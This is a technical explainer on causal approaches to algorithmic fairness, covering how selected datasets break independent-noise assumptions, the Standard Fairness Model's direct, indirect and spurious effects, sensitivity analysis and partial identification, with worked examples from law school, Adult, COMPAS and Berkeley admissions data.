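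The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson showed in 2014 how to give some statistical results about race a causal meaning without imagining a change of race. They ask how much of a racial gap would remain if the groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic circumstances early in life. Suppose that 60% of children in group 0 and 20% in group 1 are born into poor families, with these average test scores:

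| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Born into a poor family | 40 | 42 |
| Born into a better-off family | 50 | 52 |
| Average for the group | 44 | 50 |

If only 20% of the children in group 0 had been born into poor families, their average would have been 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 48. Equalising family circumstances would therefore reduce the 6-point gap by 4 points, leaving 2.

This calculation requires that, within each racial group, nothing unmeasured affects both family circumstances and test scores. That is a demanding condition, but it allows race to have causes and its noise to depend on other variables. VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of components such as skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. That reading requires that each component could in principle be changed and that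 confounding is adequately controlled. The weaker reading is easier to defend, but it can't replace the counterfactual in the definition of counterfactual fairness, because it concerns group averages rather than what a particular child would have scored.

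## When the data are a selected group

Of the attributes in the previous section, sex at birth comes closest to random assignment, so in a whole population its noise term is plausibly independent of the other noise terms. But fairness datasets usually cover only people who applied for something, took out a loan or came before a court. Fawkes and colleagues argue that even if ancestral closure and independent noise hold in the whole population, they generally fail within such a group.

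In an invented example, a school draws its applicants from a population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Half of each sex is highly qualified. Sex affects who applies but has no effect on anyone's qualifications.

| | People | Chance of applying | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, highly qualified | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Men, others | 500 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Women, highly qualified | 500 | 0.6 | 300 |
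| Women, others | 500 | 0.1 | 50 |

Among the applicants, 67% of the men (400 of 600) and 86% of the women (300 of 350) are highly qualified. If an analyst has data only on applicants, makes sex a root node and assumes independent noise, she has to treat this 19-point gap as an effect of sex. Her model then implies that at least 19% of the male applicants are not highly qualified but would have been if they were women, when in fact this is true of none of them.

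The error also affects predictions. A predictor that gives a 1 to every highly qualified applicant and a 0 to everyone else is counterfactually fair, because nobody's qualifications depend on sex, but it looks unfair under the analyst's model. Any predictor that is fair under her model satisfies demographic parity among the applicants. If she achieves this by lowering the share of women who get a 1 to 67%, two in nine highly qualified women get a 0.

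### How selection links the noise terms

Let S = 1 for people in the dataset. Sex and qualifications both affect whether a person applies, so S is a collider between them, and the two become associated when we look only at people with S = 1. Women who aren't highly qualified seldom apply, so the fact that an applicant is a woman is evidence that she is highly qualified.

Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, show how to turn a causal model of a population into a model of a selected group. The equations stay the same, but the noise terms take the distribution they have within the group. In one of their examples, a car starts only if its battery and starter both work, and the two fail independently. A mechanic sees only cars that failed to start, so if the battery of one of these cars is fine, its starter must be broken. The noise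 terms are therefore dependent in the mechanic's model, and the graph needs a bidirected arrow between battery and starter even though they have no common cause. Chen and colleagues add selection to the explanations that Reichenbach's principle allows for a correlation.

They also warn about interventions on variables that affect selection, as sex does here. If everyone in the population had been a woman and had then decided whether to apply, 86% of the applicants would have been highly qualified. The analyst's model predicts this correctly. But counterfactual fairness concerns the people who actually applied. If the 600 male applicants had been women, 67% of them would still have been highly qualified, whether or not they would have applied. The analyst's model gets this second figure wrong, so restricting her conclusions to applicants doesn't make them correct.

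Selection does not necessarily spoil ordinary prediction in the same way. For models trained on a selected group and then used on everyone, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) concludes that the best possible predictor for the selected group is also the best for the full population if its inputs d-separate S from the outcome. At the invented school, application depends only on sex and qualifications. If first-year grades depend only on qualifications, grades and qualifications are related in the same way among applicants as in the population. The analyst could then predict grades correctly for everyone and still be wrong about what any man would have been like as a woman.

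### The condition for correct counterfactuals

To make the argument precise, Fawkes and colleagues assume that closure and independent noise hold in a true causal model of the whole population. The model records an empty value for any feature a person lacks, such as college grades for someone who never went to college. They apply this assumption to sex at birth but leave out race, because they doubt it holds for race even in a whole population.

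Their Proposition 2 states that some model with closure and independent noise both fits the selected data and gives the true counterfactuals if and only if

X_{A←a} ⊥ A given S = 1, for every value a

This is ignorability under selection. One direction follows from the earlier derivation. Any such model implies ignorability among the people it describes, so it can't match true counterfactuals that violate ignorability. For the other direction, Fawkes and colleagues construct a model in which a person's noise term is the full list of features she would have under each value of A, much like the pair of potential scores in Silva's example. This construction treats all the features as a single variable, so selection could make the features' own noise terms depend on one another without violating the condition.

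For the law school data, the condition means that if the male applicants had been born female, their grades and scores would have had the same distribution as those of the actual female applicants. Fawkes and colleagues suggest imagining the same data from the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education. Most men who went to college then would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades. A model fitted to the applicants would still assign each of them the grades he would have earned as a woman.

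Proposition 3 turns the condition into a requirement on selection. Ignorability under selection holds if and only if

P(S_{A←a} = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S_{A←a'} = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a')

for all a and a' and all features x that occur in group a. To see why, apply Bayes' rule to the selected members of group a:

P(X_{A←a} = x | A = a, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | X_{A←a} = x, A = a) · P(X_{A←a} = x | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a)

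The same formula holds with a' in place of a after the bar, and ignorability under selection requires the two results to be equal. Because ignorability holds in the whole population, the factor P(X_{A←a} = x | A = a) is the same for both groups and cancels. This leaves each group's chance of selection given X_{A←a} = x, divided by its average chance of selection. For group a', the chance given X_{A←a} = x is the chance of selection for people who would have had features x in group a. Since the groups are alike in the population, it equals the chance of selection that people in group a with features x would have had as members of a'.

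The denominators in Proposition 3 allow one group to have a lower chance of selection, provided that belonging to it reduces everyone's chance in the same proportion. Without them, the proposition would require selection itself to be counterfactually fair. The invented school fails the proportionality requirement. A highly qualified man's chance of applying is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times the average for men, but if he were a woman, his chance would be 0.6/0.35 = 1.71 times the average for women. If women applied with probability 0.4 when highly qualified and 0.2 otherwise, both ratios would be 1.33, and 67% of the applicants of each sex would be highly qualified.

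It follows as a corollary that, under the same assumption about the population, all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity in the dataset if and only if ignorability under selection holds. This fits the simulations by Anthis and Veitch, in which a counterfactually fair predictor had unequal rates of positive predictions once they introduced selection.

### When the assumptions can survive

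Fawkes and colleagues list three situations in which an analyst could still defend a model with closure and independent noise:

1. The dataset covers the whole population, as a census does.
2. The dataset is a selected group, but either A has no influence on selection, even through the features, or the features' noise has none. Random sampling is one example. A survey that deliberately recruits more women than men, but chooses at random within each sex, is another.
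3. Both influence selection, but in exactly the proportions that Proposition 3 requires.

A selection rule that ignores A can still fail the second condition if it uses features that A affects. Suppose an exam score is 30 + 6A + U, where U is spread evenly between −10 and 10 in both groups, and the dataset consists of everyone who scored at least 36.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of U in the dataset | 6 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
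| Average score in the dataset | 38 | 41 |
| Average score if all had been in group 1 | 44 | 41 |

The gap in the data is 3 points, half the true effect. Members of group 0 needed a higher U to reach 36, so if those in the dataset had belonged to group 1, they would have outscored its actual members.

The third condition violates faithfulness, because the independence comes from an exact balance of effects and not from the structure of the graph. Fawkes and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could argue for such a balance in a fairness setting, but it doesn't always require a coincidence. Suppose all the men hear about the school but only half of the women do, whatever their qualifications, and everyone who hears about it applies with a probability that depends only on qualifications. At every level of qualification, women then apply at half the rate of men, as Proposition 3 requires.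 Chen and colleagues show that a graph that represents such filters as separate steps can need fewer bidirected arrows than one that merges them. The defence works here only because sex doesn't affect qualifications. If it did, the second filter, the decision to apply, would cause the same problem as the exam cut-off.

The appeal to faithfulness also has a technical gap. The graph contains both a person's actual features and the features she would have if A were a, and these are identical whenever her A is a. This deterministic relationship can make two variables independent even when the graph has an open path between them. Fawkes's doctoral thesis, *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), closes the gap with an example. A and a hidden factor are both coin tosses, X is 1 if they differ, and the dataset includes only people with X = 1. Everyone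 in it would have had X = 0 in the other group, so ignorability under selection fails. If it fails for one model with this graph and discrete variables, it fails for almost all of them. The example is also an extreme case of selection hiding an effect. Everyone in the dataset has X = 1, so A appears to have no effect, although it changes X for every person.

### A test based on group sizes

Proposition 3 also gives a test that can sometimes rule out these models. Let a stand for women and a' for men, and write r and r' for the overall chances of selection among women and among men. Setting A to its actual value changes nothing, so we can rearrange the proposition as

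P(S = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(S_{A←a'} = 1 | X = x, A = a) · r / r'

The first factor on the right is a probability and can't exceed 1. Therefore

P(S = 1 | X = x, A = a) ≤ r / r'

By Bayes' rule, r / r' equals the ratio of women to men in the dataset divided by the same ratio in the population, so an analyst can compute it from group sizes alone. The result is Corollary 5. One line of the published proof has a where it should have a', but the final bound is correct. If women enter a dataset at half the rate of men, for example, each woman's chance of entering must be half what it would have been if she were a man, so it cannot exceed one half.

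Fawkes and colleagues calculated the threshold for women in three datasets.

| Dataset | Share of women | Highest chance of inclusion that any woman can have |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% | 0.475 |
| Law school | 43.8% | 0.753 |
| German Credit | 31% | 0.421 |

The value for Adult is 0.477 in their discussion, but the shares they used give 0.475. The law school figure is less certain. In the appendix, they calculate 0.789 by assuming that women made up 49.7% of the US population, but that looks like the share of men. With the 50.9% they used for Adult, the result would be 0.752, close to the figure in the table.

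Adult exceeds its threshold because it has fixed inclusion rules. Everyone in the census file who met the minimums for working hours and earnings is in the dataset, so a woman who met them had an inclusion probability of 1. Under ignorability, her probability of inclusion as a man would have been 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible. So if ignorability holds in the population, no model with closure and independent noise can give the correct counterfactuals for sex in Adult. The same argument applies to any dataset with fixed inclusion rules that members of one group are less likely to meet.

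This affects published results. Nabi and Shpitser used the Adult dataset to estimate path-specific effects of sex, as did *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that these experiments don't meet the conditions that guarantee the effects can be determined from the data. The hidden common causes in Nabi and Shpitser's graph don't affect sex, so the graph cannot represent the dependence that selection creates.

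The chance of 1 is calculated with the census file as the whole population. Among all Americans, every woman's chance of being in Adult is far below 0.475. The argument still works if the file is a random sample of Americans, because random sampling preserves ignorability and only the later inclusion rules can break it.

For the other two datasets, the thresholds alone are not enough. An analyst would also need to know, for example, what share of all women with a particular entrance score and grade average took part in the law school survey, which requires information about women who are not in the data.

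Fawkes and colleagues stress that passing the test is poor evidence that the assumptions hold. At the invented school, the threshold for women is 0.35/0.6 = 0.58, and highly qualified women slightly exceed it, with a 0.6 chance of applying. If everyone were half as likely to apply, that chance would fall to 0.3 while the threshold stayed at 0.58, so the school would pass. Yet 67% of the male applicants and 86% of the female applicants would still be highly qualified, and an independent-noise model would be wrong in exactly the same way.

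### The disabled applicant

Fawkes and colleagues use another law school example to argue that these models can be unfair to the people they should protect. Suppose a disability halves the time that a person can study or work each day. An applicant who earned a college degree and did well enough on the entrance exam to apply despite this disability is probably exceptional, and would have had outstanding results without it. But a model with independent noise matches the disabled applicants as a group to the other applicants as a group. Under that model, she would have been an average applicant without the disability, and a predictor that is fair under the model would treat her as one.

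Silva replies that counterfactual fairness would recognise her ability. He compares two applicants with the same score x, of whom only the first is disabled. He assumes that the disability never raises anyone's score, and that the predictor increases with both of a person's potential scores, the one with the disability and the one without it. The comparison then has three steps:

- The first applicant's score with the disability is x, so without it she would have scored x or more.
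- The second applicant's score without the disability is x, so with it he would have scored x or less.
- Neither of her potential scores is lower than his, so her prediction is at least as high.

The reply is correct about the definition, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which concerns counterfactuals from a model fitted to applicants. Suppose group 0 in the exam example consists of the people with the disability, which lowers scores by 6 points. Among those who scored at least 36, the group averages are 38 and 41, so a linear model with independent noise estimates the effect at 3 points. The predictor in the table is the average of a person's two potential scores.

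| Applicant | Prediction with the true effect (6 points) | Prediction with the fitted effect (3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled, scored 38 | 41 | 39.5 |
| Not disabled, scored 38 | 35 | 36.5 |
| Not disabled, scored 41 | 38 | 39.5 |

In both columns, the disabled applicant is ahead of the other applicant who scored 38, as Silva predicts. But she should also be 3 points ahead of the average applicant without a disability, who scored 41, and the fitted model ranks them equal, which is the problem Fawkes and colleagues complained of.

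Silva's assumption that the disability never raises scores can also conflict with the models under dispute. If only outstanding disabled students apply, they may score higher on average than the other applicants. In a model with closure and independent noise, the disability would then have to raise scores on average, contradicting the assumption. An analyst who keeps the assumption has to give up closure or independent noise, as Fawkes and colleagues recommend.

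The two sides disagree less about selection. Silva calls it extremely important and thinks the 2022 paper doesn't go far enough, because the way people enter a dataset often changes between training a predictor and using it. His objection to treating ancestral closure as a requirement doesn't affect the examples in this section, which are about what happens when an analyst chooses to assume closure.

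### Other readings of the counterfactual

Fawkes and colleagues consider and reject two ways to keep an independent-noise model by giving its counterfactuals a different meaning.

One could restrict the model to people who would have been in the dataset whatever their sex, but nobody can identify them. At the invented school, between 40% and 60% of highly qualified people would apply whatever their sex, and between 0% and 10% of the others would. Highly qualified people could make up from 80% to 100% of this group, depending on the coupling. Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients die during a three-year trial, because they can't identify the patients who would have survived whichever treatment they received.

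Alternatively, the counterfactual could change a person's sex only at the moment of application. This fits the intuition that a woman should get the same decision as a man with the same file. But her grades and entrance score come before the application, so the change shouldn't affect them. The right calculation would change the entry for sex and leave everything else alone, without using the model's equations for grades and scores.

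Fawkes later wrote that the main limitation of the 2022 paper is that it doesn't precisely specify the intervention. Correcting for the effects of gender since birth may differ greatly from correcting for its effects within a hiring process, and researchers could also study perceived race instead of race. He adds that closure may be questionable for some of these interventions. This limits the paper's criticism to methods that trace the effects of sex back to birth. These include the law school models, because they let sex affect college grades.

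### Choosing the population

Selection is common in the data that fairness researchers use. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 standard datasets that involve a concrete decision and found selection bias in 85% of them. They use the term broadly, to include cases where a bank knows about repayment only for the people it lent to, as well as cases where some people never enter the data.

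They argue that analysts should state which population they want a fairness claim to cover. It should include at least the people the predictor will be used on, but sometimes a wider population is more appropriate. For example, a company with a history of discriminating against women may receive few applications from women because they know not to apply. Its decisions could look fair among its applicants even though its past discrimination affected who applied.

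The Berkeley admissions data raise the same issue, because the earlier argument that admissions were not counterfactually fair assumed relative exogeneity among the applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* notes that its data may come from a selected group but doesn't address the consequences. If well-qualified men were more likely to apply than equally qualified women, or poorly qualified men were less likely to apply than equally qualified women, men and women could have been admitted at different rates even if no applicant's chances depended on sex.

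## Fairness analysis when the assumptions fail

An analyst who can't defend ancestral closure or independent noise can still study fairness under weaker assumptions, though her answer will usually be less precise. She can add the dependence she suspects to her model, work out how badly it could mislead her, accept a range of answers instead of a single one, or look for patterns in the data that a fair process could not produce.

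### The Standard Fairness Model

Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into four groups. Besides the protected attribute A and the outcome Y, there are mediators W, which A may affect, and background features Z, which A doesn't affect. Their Standard Fairness Model allows these arrows:

A → W, A → Y, W → Y, Z → W, Z → Y, A ↔ Z

The bidirected arrow lets A share a hidden cause with the background features, but no other two groups may share one. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that how the variables within Z or within W affect one another makes no difference to the group-level effects they measure, so the analyst doesn't need to know this.

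A hypothetical lender's applicants belong to group 0 or group 1 and live in a richer or a poorer district. District is the background feature, and a good credit record is the mediator. In group 1, 80% of applicants live in the richer district and 70% have a good record. In group 0, the figures are 20% and 40%. Credit records don't depend on district. An applicant's chance of approval is 20%, plus 30 percentage points for living in the richer district, 20 for a good record and 4 for belonging to group 1.

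The lender approves 62% of group 1 and 34% of group 0. We can explain the 28-point gap by starting with group 0 and turning it into group 1 one step at a time.

| | Approved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, actual | 34% | |
| Group 1, if an intervention set A to 0 | 52% | 18 points, spurious effect |
| The same people with their actual credit records | 58% | 6 points, indirect effect |
| Group 1, actual | 62% | 4 points, direct effect |

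The direct effect is the part that comes from the lender's response to A itself, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through W. The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the groups if everyone had A = 0:

P(Y_{A←0} = y | A = 1) − P(Y_{A←0} = y | A = 0)

Under relative exogeneity, ignorability makes these two probabilities equal, so the spurious effect is zero and the whole gap is an effect of A. The Standard Fairness Model allows other values. Among people with the same background features, A shares no hidden cause with the outcome, so the analyst can calculate the spurious effect from the data:

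Σ_z P(y | A = 0, z) · [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)]

The lender approves 58% of group 0 applicants from the richer district and 28% of those from the poorer one. The share of members in the richer district is 60 percentage points higher for group 1 than for group 0, so the formula gives 0.6 × 58 − 0.6 × 28 = 18 points.

Plečko and Bareinboim connect these effects to two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment concerns the direct effect, since it depends on whether a decision-maker would have treated a similar person from another group differently. Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group, so it covers indirect and spurious effects. A company can defend such a practice as a business necessity. For example, the lender might argue that credit records predict repayment. The court would then still have to consider the 18 points due to district.

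The three effects are averages, so they can hide discrimination. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a similar young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than a similar older woman. Half of the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. Among young applicants, the effect is 20 points. Among women, it is nearly 4 points, because a hidden factor makes female applicants younger on average than male ones. An analyst can calculate all these figures under the Standard Fairness Model. She can't calculate the effect when she also conditions on the mediators, as the definition of counterfactual fairness requires, because that effect depends on the coupling between people and their counterparts even when all the noise is independent.

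### Redlining and the direction of an arrow

Suppose the lender adopts a simpler rule: approve everyone in the richer district and nobody else. This is an extreme form of redlining. The lender then approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

If A is race and the graph has only a bidirected arrow between race and district, the rule is counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's race would not change her district or the decision she gets. If the graph instead has an arrow from race to district, district is a descendant of race and the rule is not counterfactually fair. With independent noise, 80% of group 0 would have lived in the richer district if they had belonged to group 1, so at least 60% of group 0 would have received a different decision.

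Data on race and district fit both graphs equally well. Choosing between them requires historical evidence, such as whether landlords turned away tenants of one race. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a background feature, but say they make no claim about whether location affects race or race affects location. In this case, however, the direction of the effect determines whether the rule is fair.

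The Standard Fairness Model does reveal that the simple rule has a spurious effect of 60 points under the first graph, which an analyst who reported only counterfactual fairness would miss. Under the second graph, the same 60 points are an indirect effect. An analyst who considers both kinds of effect unacceptable can object to the rule without settling the direction of the arrow.

Sometimes neither graph is right. Landlords may have turned people away because of their race, and family history may have influenced both race and where people live. District then can't go in Z because race affects it, and it can't go in W because it shares a hidden cause with race. Recording two districts can solve this. The applicant's birth district goes in Z, and her current district goes in W.

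The remaining assumption is also hard to satisfy for race. It requires the hidden history behind the bidirected arrow to affect credit records and loan decisions only through the background features. Family wealth at birth is associated with race and can affect a credit record directly, so the analyst must measure it and include it in Z. Otherwise she will count some of its influence as an indirect effect of race.

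### How the choice of variables changes the answer

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a tool that automates this analysis. The user supplies a dataset and specifies which columns are the protected attribute, the outcome, the background features and the mediators. The tool estimates the probabilities, applies the formulas, and passes the results to a language model, which writes a report. FairMind defines the spurious effect slightly differently, as the observed gap minus the average effect of A in the whole population. In the lending example, both definitions give 18 points.

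In two of their examples, they use the Adult dataset to ask why women are more likely than men to have an income of $50,000 or less.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Background features | Education | Family relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Gap between women and men | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
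| Spurious effect | Small | 16.8 points |

Most of the gap appears to be a direct effect of sex in the first analysis, but almost none of it does in the second. Berarducci and colleagues attribute the gap in the second analysis mainly to confounding by family relationship.

That conclusion is hard to accept. The relationship column in Adult separates husbands from wives, so its value depends partly on sex, and the Standard Fairness Model doesn't allow effects of sex in Z. The formula also compares men and women within each category, but almost no women are recorded as husbands. FairMind still returns an answer because it adds one imaginary record for every possible value when it estimates probabilities. This smoothing probably also explains why the gap differs between the two analyses, since it has more influence when additional variables divide the data into smaller cells.

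If the analyst treated relationship as a mediator, nearly all of the gap would probably be counted as an effect of sex, because native country contributes almost nothing. The arithmetic can be automated, but the user still has to make the causal judgement on which the result depends.

### Letting the noise terms correlate

Sensitivity analysis determines how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. It goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Researchers cannot estimate the strength of an unmeasured cause from the data, so they try a range of values and ask experts which are plausible.

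Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply the idea to predictors that an analyst has built to be counterfactually fair. For the law school data, they start with a working model in which race affects earlier grades and the entrance score, grades also affect the score, and the noise terms are independent. The method then has five steps:

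1. Fit the working model, and train a predictor on its estimated noise terms. The predictor is fair if the working model is correct.
2. Fit the same equations again, this time assuming that the noise terms of grades and score have a correlation of p.
3. Use this second model to compute each student's grades and score if her race were different.
4. Put these counterfactual marks through the working model and the predictor.
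5. Square the difference between the result and the student's original prediction, and average over all students.

The average is their measure of counterfactual unfairness. Repeating the procedure for many values of p gives a curve of unfairness against p. A school could decide how much unfairness it would tolerate, read off the smallest correlation that produces that much, and ask whether hidden causes could plausibly create a correlation that strong.

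With three or more features, there are several correlations to choose, and setting them all to the largest permitted value isn't always the worst case. It may also be impossible, since three noise terms can't all have correlations of −0.9 with one another. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore limit the size of every correlation and use gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the correlations in the direction that increases unfairness. This keeps each correlation within the limit but doesn't guarantee that the correlations are jointly possible. Gradient ascent can also stop at a local peak, in which case the true worst-case unfairness is higher than the value found.

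### Why the protected attribute matters most

In these experiments, the noise terms of the features may correlate with one another but not with the noise of A. Relative exogeneity therefore still holds, and in a linear model the hidden cause does no harm at all. An earlier section used these equations:

X2 = 3.0 + 0.2·A + U2

X1 = 15 + 5·A + 5·X2 + U1

Suppose that hidden ability accounts for part of the relationship between grades and scores, and that the correct second equation is

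X1 = 24 + 5.6·A + 2·X2 + U1*

where U1* equals U1 + 3·U2 and so correlates with U2. Both versions fit the data equally well. They disagree about the effect of grades on scores, but they agree about race. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises grades by 0.2, and it raises the score by 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6 points in the first version and by 5.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 6 points in the second. The working model's estimate of U1 is X1 − 15 − 5·A − 5·X2, which changes by 6 − 5 − 1 = 0. A predictor that uses this estimate is still exactly fair.

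Kilbertus and colleagues allow curved relationships and penalize large coefficients when fitting the equations, so this cancellation isn't exact in their experiments. With the law school data, unfairness rises noticeably as p goes from 0 to about 0.1, increases slowly until about 0.9, and then rises again. Negative correlations produce less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise comes from a slight misfit of the model and the last from numerical instability. If they are right, we can't learn much about hidden causes from either rise.

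Their second experiment uses the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. All three noise terms may correlate. The curve has the same shape.

In both experiments, the fair predictor's unfairness is lower than that of two ordinary predictors at every level of correlation. But Kilbertus and colleagues score the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions differ from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions change when race changes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the fair predictor is less sensitive to race than the others under hidden confounding.

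A hidden cause of A would be a harder test. Kilbertus and colleagues write that their method doesn't require A to be exogenous and that they assume it only to simplify the presentation, but they report no experiment that drops the assumption. The earlier example of religion and region shows what such an experiment would involve. The groups' average scores differ by 2.2 points. If hidden causes account for δ of those points, the effect of religion is 2.2 − δ, and changing A from 0 to 1 changes the predictor X − 2.2A by −δ. An analyst who believes that δ can't exceed 0.5 would report a worst-case change of 0.5 points. The correct value of δ is 1.2, but she couldn't tell from the average scores that her limit was too low.

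In 2024, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel developed a neural method for this kind of confounding. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the method builds on models like Plečko and Bareinboim's and analyzes how sensitive a predictor's fairness is to hidden causes that affect the protected attribute. The experiments of Kilbertus and colleagues leave out this case. The method doesn't address a hidden cause of both department and admission, which is the relevant problem in the Berkeley case.

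### Ranges instead of single answers

An analyst can avoid guessing the strength of a hidden cause by using partial identification, which means finding all the answers compatible with the data and the graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does this for data in which every variable has a limited number of categories.

The analysis is difficult because a hidden cause could take any number of values and affect the other variables in any way. The paper proves that a limited number of values is enough. For example, four yes-or-no variables can form 16 different records. Whatever the true hidden causes are, hidden variables with 17 states each can reproduce both the distribution of these records and the fairness measure of interest. A computer can then search through models of this size.

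The algorithm searches by random sampling. It assigns each person in the data a hidden state, chooses equations that reproduce the person's record, and updates the probabilities of the states. It repeats these steps thousands of times, each time producing a complete model and computing the fairness measure from it. The middle 95% of the results form the reported interval.

The authors simulated 50,000 records with known direct, indirect and spurious effects, and the intervals contained all three. They then analyzed COMPAS, a tool for assessing defendants' risk of reoffending. They divided every variable into two categories and counted a risk score above 5 out of 10 as high. To find the graph, they combined an algorithm that allows for hidden causes with their own background assumptions.

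The table gives the intervals in percentage points. The signs follow the lending example, so the three effects in any one model add up to the gap.

| Gap in the share of high scores | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants minus others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Defendants over 30 minus younger ones | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
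| Men minus women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The narrow interval for race follows almost entirely from the graph, which contains no chain of arrows from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the observed gap. The paper concludes that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for the same dataset, race can affect both the score and the record of earlier offences, so an analyst who used it would need further evidence to draw that conclusion.

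The paper also describes the result for race as the increase in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been African-American. This misreads the spurious effect, which compares two groups of people under the same value of A. According to the paper's own graph, changing a defendant's race would not change the score. The authors argue more convincingly that a spurious gap of about 25 points in an algorithm's output may still be unfair, because the hidden link could be the defendant's postcode, as in redlining.

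For age, the graph allows all three effects, and the intervals are much wider. The interval for the spurious effect covers 58 points and includes zero, so the direction of the effect is unclear. The interval for the direct effect lies entirely below zero, which suggests that the score itself treats older defendants as less risky.

The study also estimated the effect that defines counterfactual fairness, which compares people who have the same record. For a woman with a misdemeanour charge and at most two earlier offences, being a man would raise the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For a woman with a felony charge and more than two earlier offences, it would lower the chance by 2 to 41 percentage points. Neither interval includes zero, so this is evidence that the score is not counterfactually fair with respect to sex, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. For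 young defendants with at most two earlier offences, the sampling did not converge, and the study reported no interval for the effect of age.

A model outside these intervals may fit the data as well as one inside them. The algorithm needs starting assumptions about how likely different hidden states and equations are, and the data can't correct those assumptions where several models fit equally well. The paper suggests approximating the true limits of what is possible with the lowest and highest sampled values, which would give wider ranges and might require many more samples.

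### What a test can reject

A narrower approach is to test whether any model without discrimination could have produced the data. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* applies such a test to the university's 1973 graduate admissions to check whether sex directly affected admission. Let A be sex, D the department and Y admission. The model allows a hidden cause of D and Y, such as technical skill, but no hidden cause of A and no selection of applicants into the data.

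As Kruskal objected, such a hidden cause makes comparisons of admission rates within departments unreliable. But some patterns are still impossible without discrimination. Suppose sex has no direct effect. Each applicant then has a fixed result that she or he would get in department d, regardless of sex. Call a person admissible if that result is admission. Nothing hidden affects sex, so the same share of men and women are admissible. The men whom the department admitted are among the admissible men, and the women whom it rejected are among the inadmissible women. The two shares therefore can't add up to more than 100%. In symbols, for every department d and any values a and a',

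P(D = d, Y = 1 | A = a) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | A = a') ≤ 1

Pearl derived these instrumental-variable inequalities in 1995. For example, suppose that 90% of male applicants and 90% of female applicants apply to the same department, which admits 80% of the men and 30% of the women. The men it admits are 72% of all male applicants, and the women it rejects are 63% of all female applicants. These shares add up to 135%, above the inequalities' limit of 100%, so no hidden difference in skill could explain the result without direct discrimination.

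*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* used data from the six largest departments. It drew a million possible distributions in proportion to how well they fitted the data, and none violated the inequalities. It also proved that, with two sexes, two possible decisions and any finite number of departments, data that satisfy the inequalities always fit some model without a direct effect. Models with a direct effect can fit too, so the paper calls fairness "undecidable" from these data, whereas Bickel and his colleagues had found no pattern of discrimination.

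The test could not have found discrimination in these data. The share of men admitted to a department and the share of women rejected by it can't add up to more than the shares of men and women who applied there. The department with the largest combined share, labelled C in the dataset, received applications from 325 of the 2,691 men and 593 of the 1,835 women, or 12% and 32%. Even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the total would have been 44%, and a violation requires more than 100%. A department could therefore violate the test only if its shares of the men and women averaged more than 50%. Including the university's other departments would make every share smaller and the test even weaker.

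The same reasoning gives limits on the size of the direct effect in each department. In department C, 120 men and 202 women won places. The effect of being a woman on the chance of admission could be as low as

202/1,835 + 205/2,691 − 1 = −81 points

or as high as

1 − 391/1,835 − 120/2,691 = +74 points

where 205 and 391 are the numbers of men and women whom the department rejected. The range is this wide because most applicants chose other departments, and the data don't show how department C would have treated them.

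The result applies only to direct discrimination. Under the same assumptions, the gap in overall admission rates is still enough to reject counterfactual fairness in its original form, as explained earlier.

Selection would not change the verdict of "undecidable". If the way people came to apply linked sex with skill, even more models could explain the data. But if the inequalities had failed, either selection or discrimination could have explained the failure.

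### The cost in precision

| Approach | Hidden causes allowed | What the analyst gets | Precision in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Fairness Model | Between A and the background features | One figure for each effect on a group | No range, but the direct effect in Adult went from 16 points to −0.5 with different variables |
| Sensitivity analysis (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Between the features, in the reported experiments | The worst unfairness found for each limit on the correlations | Depends on a limit that the data can't supply |
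| Partial identification by sampling | Any that the graph allows | A 95% interval | From 4 points wide for race to 58 for age, both for the spurious effect |
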